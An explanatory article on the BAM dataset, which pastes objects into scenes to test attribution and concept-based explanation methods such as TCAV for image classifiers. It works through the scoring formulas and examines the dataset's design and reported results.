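# The BAM dataset: testing concept-based explanations with objects pasted into scenes

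## Concept-based explanations and the problem of checking them

BAM ("Benchmarking Attribution Methods") is a set of images for testing explanations of image classifiers. Yang and Kim introduced it at Google in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019). An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a bedroom with a dog on the rug and gives its highest score to "bedroom". An explanation method, a second program that analyses the first, then lists the dog among the things that mattered. The classifier may use dogs to recognise bedrooms because many bedrooms in its training photographs had dogs in them, or the dog may have made no difference and the explanation may be wrong. Someone who has only the photograph, the label and the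 explanation cannot tell which.

### Pixels and concepts

Researchers call this type of procedure an attribution method. It scores how much each input feature, or each concept, mattered to a model's output. Many attribution methods for images score pixels and produce a saliency map, a heat map in which bright pixels have high scores. For the bedroom photograph, the map might show a bright patch over the dog.

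A saliency map is a local explanation, meaning that it covers one picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the problem this creates for someone who wants to know about a whole class. If the maps for two cat pictures differ in how brightly the ears light up, the user has to go through the maps and judge by eye how important ears are to the label "cat". Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out that averaging the maps does not solve this. The same pixel can fall on an ear in one photograph and on the wallpaper in the next. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, observe that even a correct saliency map shows only where the important pixels are. A bright patch over a dog might stand for the dog, for brown fur, or for any furry texture.

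Concept-based methods explain a model in terms of concepts instead of pixels. Concepts are properties that people can name, such as "dog" or "striped". The user defines a concept by supplying example images of it, and the method returns one number for that concept. The number can be a local explanation, for one picture, or a global one, for a whole class, such as whether "dog" tends to raise the bedroom score across all the bedroom pictures. Schrouff and colleagues give a medical example, in which a doctor may ask why a model gave a particular patient a diagnosis or why it gives that diagnosis to patients in general.

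### How TCAV scores a concept

The best-known concept method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Been Kim, its first author, and colleagues released it in 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Kim also wrote the BAM paper with one coauthor. TCAV works without retraining the classifier, and it can test concepts that are not among the classifier's labels.

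The user begins with two sets of pictures, one of the concept and one of random other things. The sets can be small; for one class, Kim and colleagues used 30 search-engine images per concept. The user feeds each picture $x$ into the network and records its activations $f_l(x)$, the list of numbers that the units of a chosen layer $l$ output. If the layer has $m$ units, each picture becomes a point in an $m$-dimensional space.

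Next, the user trains a linear classifier to separate the concept points from the random points. The concept activation vector (CAV) for concept $C$, written $v_C^l$, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points toward the concept's side.

The rest of the network turns the activations at layer $l$ into a score for each class. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the part that computes the score for class $k$. For each picture $x$ in that class, TCAV takes the directional derivative of the score along the CAV. This is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a very small distance in the concept's direction:

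$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this number is positive. If the class has $n$ pictures and the derivative is above zero for $n^{+}$ of them, then

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{n^{+}}{n}.$$

A made-up layer with only two units shows the arithmetic. Say the dog pictures produce activations scattered around the point (4, 5) and the random pictures produce activations around (1, 1), with the same spread in every direction. The best straight boundary then runs at right angles to the line between the two centres. That line has the direction (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). Now let the rest of the network compute the bedroom score as $h(a_1,a_2)=2a_1-\tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2$. The gradient is $(2,-a_2)$, so the derivative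 along the CAV is

$$S=0.6\times 2-0.8\,a_2=1.2-0.8\,a_2.$$

Five bedroom pictures whose second activations are 0.5, 1, 1.25, 2 and 3 have derivatives of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, −0.4 and −1.2. Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score of "dog" for "bedroom" is 0.6.

The score counts only the signs of the derivatives and ignores their sizes, so it doesn't mean that dogs account for 60% of the decision. In the example, the five derivatives average −0.04, so a nudge towards "dog" slightly lowers the bedroom score on average, even though it raises the score for most of the pictures. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that includes the sizes. Schrouff and colleagues add that a derivative describes only the effect of a tiny step, so a large derivative could belong to a concept that can raise a prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or to one that can raise it only from 0.9 to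 0.92.

The scores still need a significance test, because any two sets of pictures will yield a CAV, including two sets of random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a two-sided t-test rejects the hypothesis that its scores average 0.5. They told Schrouff and colleagues that their published code instead compares the concept's scores with the scores of CAVs from random images. If random CAVs in the two-unit layer also scored around 0.6, the dog's 0.6 would not count as evidence.

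On two widely used networks, TCAV gave some results that fit common sense, such as high scores of "red" for fire engines and "striped" for zebras, and some uncomfortable ones, such as a high score of "female" for aprons. Such results make methods like TCAV appealing, but they are hard to check. Nicolson and colleagues found that the scores can shift with the choice of layer, and nobody had an independent record of how the networks used concepts such as "striped" or "female".

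### Correlated, encoded, used

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's output. For example, the classifier relies on the dog in the bedroom photograph if removing the dog, and changing nothing else, would change the bedroom score. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model relies on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness a little more broadly, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they want researchers to treat it as a matter of degree. They argue that because explanations are simplifications, every method will fail on some input, so a single failure is weak evidence about whether the method is useful.

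A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the standard example throughout, a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a network can do well by using the background, but it then fails on a landbird photographed by a lake. What counts as spurious depends on the task. If the task were to recognise habitats, the water would be the proper evidence and the bird would be the spurious cue. The survey also distinguishes spurious correlations, which are present in the data, from shortcuts, which exist only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

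Three possible facts about the dog are easy to confuse. First, dogs may be more common in the training set's bedrooms than in its kitchens, which anyone can check by counting. Second, the network may encode the concept, meaning that its activations carry enough information about whether a dog is present for a small classifier trained on them, called a probe, to tell dog pictures from others. Third, the network may use the concept, meaning that it relies on it to make predictions. Neither of the first two facts implies the third.

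A network may not clearly encode a feature even when that feature correlates with the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on synthetic pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label without error. A probe could read the colour almost perfectly from the trained network, but the shape much less well. In some layers the shape was harder to read than before training.

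A network can encode features even when it has no task to use them for. Hermann and Lampinen also probed an untrained network, showing it pictures of large letters built out of small ones. From its last convolutional layer, they could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made the same point with trained language models. They trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A probe recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the same encoder was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. If probe accuracy measured whether an encoder uses tense for its task, the first figure should have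 been far lower. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with.

Decoding can also miss information that a model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, to count black shapes on a grid. They copied the activations of one patch from a run on one picture into a run on another to see whether the count changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, yet copying that patch changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying the patch could flip the answer. The experiment used one small network and very artificial images, but it is enough to show that such mismatches can occur. They also appear in language models. *Decodability is Not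 Causality* (2026) compared the internal features that a truthfulness probe reads with those that drive the model's true-or-false answers. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Switching off features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, against 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe used.

A CAV is the vector perpendicular to a probe's decision boundary, so a good CAV shows only that the network encodes "dog" at that layer. The directional derivative goes further by measuring how the class score, computed through the rest of the network, responds to a small change in the activations along the CAV. But the TCAV formula does not test whether that change resembles the one caused by adding a real dog to a photograph.

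### Why a convincing explanation proves little

When people are asked to check an explanation, they can judge how convincing it is. This quality is called plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that it has no place in a test of faithfulness. These judges do not know how the model works, or they would not need the explanation, so they can only compare it with their own idea of how to recognise a bedroom.

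Measuring whether explanations help people do a task does not show whether they reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

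Yang and Kim cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who randomised the parameters of a trained network and found that some saliency methods still produced visually identical maps. Those maps were therefore not showing anything the network had learned. A map that traces the outline of a dog will look good to a viewer whether or not it reflects what the network learned.

Kim and colleagues measured how much saliency maps can mislead people. They trained networks on photographs with a word written across the bottom, so that a network could learn from the photograph or from the caption. Then they showed saliency maps to 50 people online and asked how important the photograph and the caption had each been to the model. The answers were correct 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who were wrong were about as likely to feel very confident as people who were right.

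### Removing features and watching accuracy fall

If people cannot judge an explanation, it may be possible to test it on the model instead. For a long time, the usual test was to delete the pixels that the explanation marks as important and measure how far the model's accuracy drops. A good explanation should produce a steep drop. This test comes close to the definition of reliance, but it doesn't change the marked feature alone. Deleting a dog from a bedroom scene also adds a dog-shaped hole, and the network wasn't trained on images with such holes, so the hole itself may cause part of the drop.

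In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a standard network with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant value. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained the network afresh on pictures altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there. The original network had failed largely because the altered pictures were unlike those it was trained on. In a deletion test, that drop in accuracy would have counted in favour of whatever explanation had picked the pixels.

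Their remedy was to retrain the network after each removal, a procedure they named ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the explanation was about. Suppose the original classifier recognises bedrooms by the bed, and an explanation correctly names the bed. If all the beds are removed and the network is retrained, it may learn to use pillows and wardrobes instead. Accuracy then hardly changes, so the correct explanation scores badly. Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original model, and that removing more pixels will eventually expose features that stand in for one another. This is reasonable, but ROAR is still a better measure of what the data contain than of what one particular network relies on.

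Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring saliency maps improved the mean ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the map itself and so cannot add information about the model. The improvement seems to come from the shape of the area removed. A blurred map removes pixels in connected patches, which can cover a whole object. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%, although neither choice of pixels depends on the model.

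Later variants each fix part of the test. ROAD, for instance, fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining the model. Its inventors had found that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts. Song and colleagues found that blurring helps with ROAD too, in 78 of 81 comparisons. No one has settled on a good way to fill in the pixels, however. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), images unlike the training data accounted for 80% of the score in a test that starts from a filler image and adds the important pixels back. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes a similar problem for language models, where researchers assess faithfulness through proxies whose conclusions vary across tasks and models. Concepts are also difficult to test by deletion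 because a concept may have no pixels to delete. One can cut a dog out of an image, but it is unclear what to cut out to remove "striped" from a zebra.

### Building data in which the answer is known

All these tests are meant to compensate for the lack of a record of what the model relies on. Hooker and colleagues point out that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. The solution is to replace natural photographs with a dataset built so that the experimenter decides what a model can learn from.

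Kim and colleagues made an early attempt to check concept-based explanations, using captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. When the captions always match, a network can identify the class from the picture or the caption, and its makers do not know in advance which it will use. To find out, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on photographs without captions. Accuracy for cabs stayed high whatever the training captions had been like, so the networks were using the picture. Accuracy for cucumbers rose as the training captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern, which is encouraging. However, Kim and colleagues rightly call their ground truth approximate, because it comes from removing the captions, and a photograph without a caption is a little unfamiliar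 to a network trained only on captioned ones.

Yang and Kim wanted to fix the answer earlier, through the design of the training set. They reasoned that if the same grey square is pasted into every training picture of every class, it cannot help a network tell the classes apart, so it should matter less to the network than the part of the picture it covers. The same should hold for a pasted dog, provided the original pictures contain nothing like a dog. It is enough to know that the dog matters less than something else, or less to one model than to another, without knowing exactly how much it matters. Yang and Kim call this relative feature importance. An explanation that ranks the dog above the pixels it covers is a false positive, because it gives high importance to a feature the model does not rely on. A dog makes a harder test than a square because a person who reads that the dog mattered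 is likely to believe it.

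## How BAM mixes objects and scenes, and what its models rely on

Yang and Kim (2019), in *BIM*, first released BAM in July 2019 as the "Benchmark Interpretability Methods" framework. When they revised the paper in November, they renamed the framework and made a more modest claim. In July they wrote that they had the "ground truth", meaning a record of which features a model does and does not use as evidence. In November they claimed to know only the relative importance of features. The dataset stayed the same, and the software packages they published under the two names include the same image sets and models.

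### Pasting objects into scenes

Each BAM picture combines an object from one photograph with a scene from another. The objects come from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which objects are labeled pixel by pixel, so a program can cut out a dog along its outline. The scenes come from MiniPlaces, a collection of small photographs (128 pixels on each side) in 100 categories such as "abbey" and "yard". MIT's *MiniPlaces Challenge* began in 2015 as an exercise for computer vision students.

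Yang and Kim chose ten object classes, including backpack, bird and dog, and ten scene classes, including bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field. They made 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 pairs, or 100,000 in all. For each picture, a program scales the object to between a third and half the size of the scene and pastes it at a random position. If those fractions refer to the length of a side, the object fits in a box 43 to 64 pixels wide, which covers 11% to 25% of the picture. Yang and Kim concede that some of the pictures look unnatural, but argue that this does no harm because the object serves only to mark out a region of the image.

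They also discard scene photographs that already contain something from the ten object classes. Without this filter, real dogs could make dogs more common in bedrooms than in corn fields, and removing a pasted dog might leave a real one in the picture. MIT labelled the objects in only 3,502 of the 100,000 MiniPlaces training photographs, so the filter probably relied on another way of finding objects and may have missed a few.

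BAM needs 10,000 pictures of each scene, but MiniPlaces has only 1,100 photographs with public labels in each category, so the scene photographs must repeat. A typical bedroom has to appear about nine times, or more if the filter discarded many. Yang and Kim trained on a random 90% of the pictures and tested on the rest. If they drew that 90% from the finished composites, almost every bedroom in the test set also appears in the training set with something else pasted on it. Test accuracy would then be a poor measure of how well the network recognises new bedrooms. Comparing objects with scenes would still be possible, because a network that remembers a particular room is using the scene rather than the pasted object.

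### The standard set has no correlation

Every object class is equally common in every scene class. Of the 10,000 pictures with a dog, 1,000 are bedrooms, 1,000 are corn fields, and so on. Knowing that a picture contains a dog therefore doesn't help in guessing the scene, and the chance of guessing correctly stays at one in ten. Schrouff and colleagues say the labels are balanced to prevent confounding, which here would mean that an object could be used to predict the scene.

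The standard BAM pictures have no correlation between objects and scenes. This is easy to miss, because people also use the same method to create correlations on purpose. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) catalogued more than 200 datasets from fairness research in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, and their entry for BAM notes that users can control how objects correlate with scenes. Users have to build new variants to do this.

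### The files and the models

The user downloads MSCOCO and MiniPlaces and runs a script that builds the composites. In their documentation for the package, Yang and Kim (2019), in *BAM*, describe six image sets:

| Image set | Training | Validation | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| obj | 90,000 | 10,000 | Objects in scenes, with object labels |
| scene | 90,000 | 10,000 | The same pictures, with scene labels |
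| scene_only | 90,000 | 10,000 | Scenes with nothing pasted in, with scene labels |
| dog_bedroom | none | 200 | Dogs in bedrooms, with the label "bedroom" |
| bamboo_forest | none | 100 | Bamboo forests with nothing pasted in |
| bamboo_forest_patch | none | 100 | Bamboo forests with a dog patch that barely affects the model's output |

The validation pictures also come with a file that lists the corners of each pasted object, and with masks that mark the object's exact pixels. To compute their scores from these models, Yang and Kim use the masks to measure how much importance a saliency map assigns to the object.

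The release includes 13 trained networks. Yang and Kim trained the object model and the scene model on the same pictures with different labels, and a third network on the scenes alone. They trained the other ten, scene1 to scene10, on variants in which dogs appear in only some scenes. All 13 are ResNet50s, a common type of image network with 50 layers. Each started as a copy already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and Yang and Kim then adjusted all of its layers on the BAM pictures. The scene model therefore began with features for recognising many kinds of object, although its new task did not require them.

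Google distributes the dataset under the Apache 2 licence, so other researchers can train their own models on it. Schrouff and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 and a newer network, EfficientNet-B3, and reached 91% accuracy on scenes and 80% on objects. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) extended the method to more object and scene classes under the name eBAM.

### Ten variants with a dog

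Yang and Kim call a recognisable set of pixels a common feature if it appears in every training image of one or more classes. The feature's commonality, $k$, is the fraction of classes whose images all contain it. In the standard set, the common feature for the scene model is "an object", because every image has one. A particular object, such as a dog, does not qualify because it appears in only a tenth of the bedroom images.

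To vary $k$, Yang and Kim made ten more sets of 10,000 pictures each, with dogs as the only pasted objects. In the set for $k=0.1$, every bamboo forest picture has a dog, and pictures of the other nine scenes have nothing pasted in. In the set for $k=0.2$, every picture in two of the scene classes has a dog, and at $k=1.0$ every picture does.

The dog correlates with the label in the first nine of these sets, but not at $k=1.0$. In July, Yang and Kim used the same symbol for the $k=1.0$ set and the standard set. The pasted objects carry no information about the scene in either set, but a dog appears in every picture of the $k=1.0$ set and in only a tenth of the pictures in the standard set.

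Below $k=1.0$, the scenes without dogs have nothing pasted into them. A network trained on such a set can use the dogs as a cue without recognising them as dogs. It could learn to detect any pasted object, for instance by the hard edge where the pasted pixels meet the scene, and a backpack might then have the same effect as a dog. If an explanation attributes such a network's prediction to "dog", the network may actually be using the presence of any pasted object.

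### How much a dog reveals about the scene

Yang and Kim expect a dog with a lower $k$ to be more important to prediction. Some arithmetic that is not in their paper shows where this holds. If the ten scenes are equally common, dogs appear in $10k$ of them, and the probability that a picture with a dog shows a bamboo forest is

$$P(\text{bamboo forest}\mid\text{dog})=\frac{1}{10k}.$$

The probability that an image with a dog shows a bamboo forest is 1 at $k=0.1$, 1/3 at $k=0.3$ and 1/10 at $k=1.0$, where it is no better than a guess. Because every bamboo forest image has a dog, a dog is better evidence for that class when dogs are rarer in the dataset.

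The classifier has to recognise the other nine scenes too, and the absence of a dog is evidence as well. The right measure for the classifier as a whole is the mutual information, which is the average amount by which knowing whether there is a dog reduces uncertainty about the label. In these sets the label fully determines whether there is a dog, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the dog itself, known as the binary entropy of $k$:

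$$H(k)=-k\log_2 k-(1-k)\log_2(1-k).$$

The result is about 0.47 bits at $k=0.1$, 1 bit at $k=0.5$ and zero at $k=1.0$. For comparison, identifying one of ten equally likely scenes takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits.

So the dog becomes more informative overall as $k$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, although it becomes worse evidence for bamboo forest. The curve is symmetrical, so knowing whether an image has a dog is as informative at $k=0.9$ as at $k=0.1$. When nine scenes out of ten have dogs, an image without a dog must show the tenth scene, although seeing a dog reveals very little.

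The two halves of the formula show the same trade-off. A dog provides $\log_2(1/k)$ bits of evidence for each scene that has dogs, and the absence of a dog provides $\log_2(1/(1-k))$ bits for each scene that does not. At $k=0.1$, these are 3.32 bits and 0.15 bits, and at $k=0.9$ the values are reversed. The rule that rarer means more important therefore holds for a class that always has the dog, but not for the classifier as a whole.

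### Objects in the object model and the scene model

Yang and Kim claim that, for the standard set, objects matter more to the object model than to the scene model. Their argument depends on the set being balanced, the object model requiring objects, and the scene model being able to work without them.

The object model's need for objects follows almost entirely from the dataset's balance. If scenes carry no information about the object label, any program that sees only the scene will name the right object one time in ten on average. The object model is right 91.1% of the time, so it must be using the objects. When Yang and Kim gave it the original scenes without the objects, its accuracy fell to 9.7%. Any classifier would score about 10% on those pictures, so the fall is evidence that the set is balanced but adds little about this particular network. The same reasoning applies to the scene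 model, which scored 94.0% on the complete pictures and 9.8% on objects against a plain grey background.

Accuracy could have fallen in the more useful checks, but it did not. In the July results, the scene model scored 93.6% when the objects were absent, almost the same as before. The object model scored 93.1% on grey backgrounds, slightly better than on real scenes.

Like other deletion tests, these checks use pictures unlike the training data, a problem that Yang and Kim point out in other people's work. The scene model's training data included no empty scenes, and the object model's included no grey backgrounds. The problem matters little here because unfamiliar pictures usually make a network perform worse. If a network does just as well on such pictures with the objects missing, it probably did not need the objects.

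Schrouff and colleagues state that each BAM model ignores the irrelevant half of the picture, citing Yang and Kim's finding that accuracy falls to chance without the *relevant* half. That finding would hold for any classifier on balanced data, so it doesn't show that a model ignores the irrelevant half. The evidence for their statement is that the models stay accurate without the irrelevant half, and this check ought to be repeated for a new network with 80% accuracy on objects.

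The accuracy figures are also averages, which can hide changes in individual pictures. When the objects were removed, 98.3% of the scene model's correct answers stayed correct. On 10,000 test pictures, that means about 160 of its 9,400 correct answers became wrong. Since its accuracy ended at 93.6%, about 120 wrong answers must have become correct. Removing the object therefore changed the answer in at least 280 pictures, although overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The scene model may well rely on the pasted object in some pictures.

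It is hard to be sure, because removing the dog also reveals the part of the bedroom behind it. A cleaner test would replace the dog with a backpack of about the same size in the same place. Most of the hidden part would stay hidden, and the new picture would look like the ones in the training set.

Schrouff and colleagues did something similar with a simpler dataset of coloured bars. They changed one property of the bar, measured the size of the change in the model's output for each picture, and averaged those sizes so that rises and falls could not cancel out. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also builds its ground truth from interventions, estimating a feature's importance by the change in the output.

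### An object and the pixels it covers

Yang and Kim also claim that a pasted object matters less than the pixels it covers, though this claim concerns only the scene model. A dog pasted into a bedroom might cover a pillow or a headboard, so removing the dog should help the model.

In November, Yang and Kim reported that the scene model was more accurate without the objects, and that its confidence rose in 86.7% of the pictures it had classified correctly. In the rest, its confidence stayed roughly the same.

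Both results are less firm than they look. In the July figures, accuracy fell slightly instead of rising, from 94.0% with the objects to 93.6% without them. The November paper is also inconsistent about how often confidence rose. Yang and Kim give 86.7% for the scene model in the text, but their table lists 79.5% for that model and 86.7% for the object model when the scenes are removed. Confidence rose in a large majority of pictures by either figure, but if the lower one is right, it did not rise in about one in five.

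The percentage also measures only how often confidence rises, not by how much, just as a TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. The July results suggest that many of the rises are tiny. For those results, Yang and Kim measured how much the scene model's output changed when the object was removed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical. Among pictures whose predicted label stayed the same, the median was $7.7\times10^{-8}$. A rise in confidence from 0.9999996 to 0.9999998 would produce that value.

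Some of the covered pieces also contain nothing useful. If the dog hides a patch of blank wall in a photograph whose bed is in full view, the dog and the wall could be equally unimportant to the model, and there would be no correct way to rank them. Yang and Kim's claim is reasonable for most pictures, but it is a weak basis for calling an explanation of any single picture wrong.

### Whether rarer dogs matter more

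For the ten dog variants, the argument also assumes that a network will rely more on the dog when the dog is better evidence. Training does not guarantee this. A network that can already recognise bamboo forests by the bamboo has little to gain from using the dog, even if the dog is a perfect cue. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with captions, the networks identified cabs from the picture even when every caption was correct. For the same reason, *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) used bathrooms and showers, the two most easily confused scenes, to make its classifier more likely to use the pasted object.

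Yang and Kim therefore checked the assumption by measuring each of the ten networks' accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog. They picked bamboo forest at random as the class that would have dogs in all ten sets. The table shows their results next to the two quantities calculated above.

| $k$ | Chance of bamboo forest, given a dog | Information about the label (bits) | Fall in bamboo forest accuracy without the dog (points) |
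|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.88 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.97 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1/5 | 1.00 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.97 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 1/7 | 0.88 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 1/8 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.47 | −1 |
| 1.0 | 1/10 | 0 | 2 |

At $k=0.1$, accuracy fell from 97% to 78% without the dog. The network relied on the dog, but it still recognised most of the bamboo forests, even though every training image with a dog had been labelled "bamboo forest".

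The large falls at low $k$ must come from what those networks had learned about dogs and labels, not from the unfamiliarity of scenes without dogs. None of the ten networks was trained on a bamboo forest without a dog, and the one trained at $k=1.0$ had no scenes without dogs in its training data at all, yet it lost only two points.

Yang and Kim write correctly that the fall in accuracy generally shrinks as $k$ increases, but most of the change seems to happen between $k=0.6$ and $k=0.7$. Up to $k=0.6$ the falls are all between 14 and 21 points, and from $k=0.7$ onwards they are close to zero. The test set for each network probably had about 100 bamboo forests, a tenth of the 1,000 in each class. With so few pictures, chance alone typically moves an accuracy near 78% by about four points in either direction. The results are therefore too imprecise to rank the first six networks among themselves,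 or the last four, but they do support the conclusion that the dog matters more to any of the first six than to any of the last four.

The step may have a simple cause. At every $k$ below 1.0, every bamboo forest in the training set has a dog, so a network that relied completely on the dog would never predict "bamboo forest" when the dog was missing. As $k$ rises, fewer scene classes without dogs remain for the network to predict instead. The number falls from nine at $k=0.1$ to four at $k=0.6$, three at $k=0.7$ and one at $k=0.9$. If bamboo forests resemble only one or two of the other classes, the fall in accuracy would disappear as soon as those classes had dogs too. Listing the wrong answers at each $k$ would test this explanation.

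If it is, the fall in accuracy depends partly on which scenes received dogs first, and a different order could change where the drop occurs. The check also covers only one class. At $k=0.9$, removing the dog from bamboo forests makes no difference, but the network might still rely heavily on the absence of a dog to recognise the one scene that never has one. Pasting a dog into that scene would test this.

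### An order without amounts

Even where these checks succeed, they establish only relative importance. *XAI-Units* (2025), a more recent set of tests for explanation methods, classifies BAM as a toolkit without available ground truth, which is fair if ground truth means a correct value for each feature. Suppose one explanation method gives objects an importance of 0.6 in the object model and 0.5 in the scene model, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both correctly rate objects as more important in the object model, but Yang and Kim's checks cannot show which pair of numbers is closer to the truth.

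## The model contrast score and the first results

The checks on BAM's models show that a pasted object matters more to the object model than to the scene model. To test whether an explanation method detects this difference, Yang and Kim reduce each explanation to one number for the object, then subtract the scene model's number from the object model's. They call the result the model contrast score (MCS). Of their three scores, they could use only MCS on TCAV, because the other two work only for methods that score pixels. Those two scores compare pictures within a single model.

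### The average attribution of a region

A saliency map has a value for every pixel, but the test is about the dog as a whole. BAM's masks record which pixels belong to the pasted object, so a program can average the map over those pixels. Let $e_i(f,x)$ be the value that the explanation method gives to pixel $i$ of picture $x$ in model $f$, and let $m_i$ be 1 for pixels inside the object and 0 for all others. The attribution of concept $c$ in that picture is

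$$g_c(f,x)=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,e_i(f,x)}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Dividing by the number of object pixels keeps a large dog from scoring higher than a small one just because it is large. If a dog covered only four pixels, with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, its attribution would be 0.8.

Yang and Kim then average over the set $X_{\text{corr}}$ of pictures that the model classifies correctly, so that they don't blame the explanation method for the classifier's mistakes:

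$$G_c(f,X)=\frac{1}{|X_{\text{corr}}|}\sum_{x\in X_{\text{corr}}}g_c(f,x).$$

Only positive pixel values count, because the aim is to find features that a method wrongly marks as important. TCAV needs no mask, since its output is already a single number for the concept.

### Subtracting one model from the other

The model contrast score is the difference between two such averages:

$$\mathrm{MCS}=G_c(f_1,X)-G_c(f_2,X),$$

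where $f_1$ is a model that needs the concept and $f_2$ is one that does not. In the main version of the test, $f_1$ is the object model, $f_2$ is the scene model, and both receive the same standard BAM pictures. A method that gives the object region 0.8 in the object model and 0.3 in the scene model has a contrast of 0.5. A method that simply highlights edges might give the dog's outline 0.6 in both models, for a contrast of about 0.

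Checking only for a low attribution in the scene model would give a perfect result to a useless method that scores every pixel zero. Under the contrast score, that method gets 0 minus 0, no better than the edge highlighter. Yang and Kim also justify the subtraction by noting that methods use different scales, so 0.3 may mean "important" in one and "unimportant" in another.

Subtraction handles the first problem much better than the second. If a method's values all double, its contrast doubles too, although its explanations have not improved. Yang and Kim describe scaling each saliency map to run from 0 to 1, which helps, but a saliency score is still the average brightness of a patch of pixels, while a TCAV score is a share of pictures. An irrelevant concept should also raise the class score in about half the pictures, which is why Schrouff and colleagues later put TCAV's ideal contrast at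 0.5 instead of 1. A higher contrast is therefore not always better, and a ranking that includes both TCAV and saliency methods needs some caution.

The difference also doesn't show which model a method got wrong. A contrast of 0.5 could come from 0.8 for the object model and 0.3 for the scene model, where the method gives the dog too much importance in the scene model. It could also come from 0.5 and 0, where the method gets the scene model right but underrates the dog in the object model.

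In a second version of the test, $f_1$ is one of the networks trained with dogs in only some scenes, and $f_2$ is the network trained with dogs in all of them ($k=1.0$). This gives a relative contrast, as Yang and Kim call it, for each value of $k$. They expect the contrast to fall as $k$ rises and the dog becomes less useful for recognising bamboo forests.

### Two scores for single pictures

The input dependence rate uses the claim that a pasted object matters less to the scene model than the pixels it covers. For each picture $x_j$ with an object there is a partner $x_j'$, the same scene without it. The rate is the share of pairs in which the method gives the region less importance when the object is there:

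$$\mathrm{IDR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g_c(f_s,x_j)<g_c(f_s,x_j')\big].$$

Here $f_s$ is the scene model, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a map gives a headboard 0.5 and the same region 0.2 after a dog covers it, the pair counts as a success. Yang and Kim treat every failure as a false positive explanation, which is a little harsh. A map that gives a blank wall 0.01 and the dog in front of it 0.02 fails, though it wouldn't mislead anyone. A map that gives a bed 0.81 and the dog 0.80 would be misleading, but it passes.

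The input independence rate tests the opposite ability, that of leaving an explanation alone when nothing relevant has changed. It needs a picture of a dog that has almost no effect on the model, and Yang and Kim make one by optimisation. They begin with a dog patch, $\delta$, added to a scene $x$. Keeping the model fixed, they adjust the patch's pixels step by step to minimise

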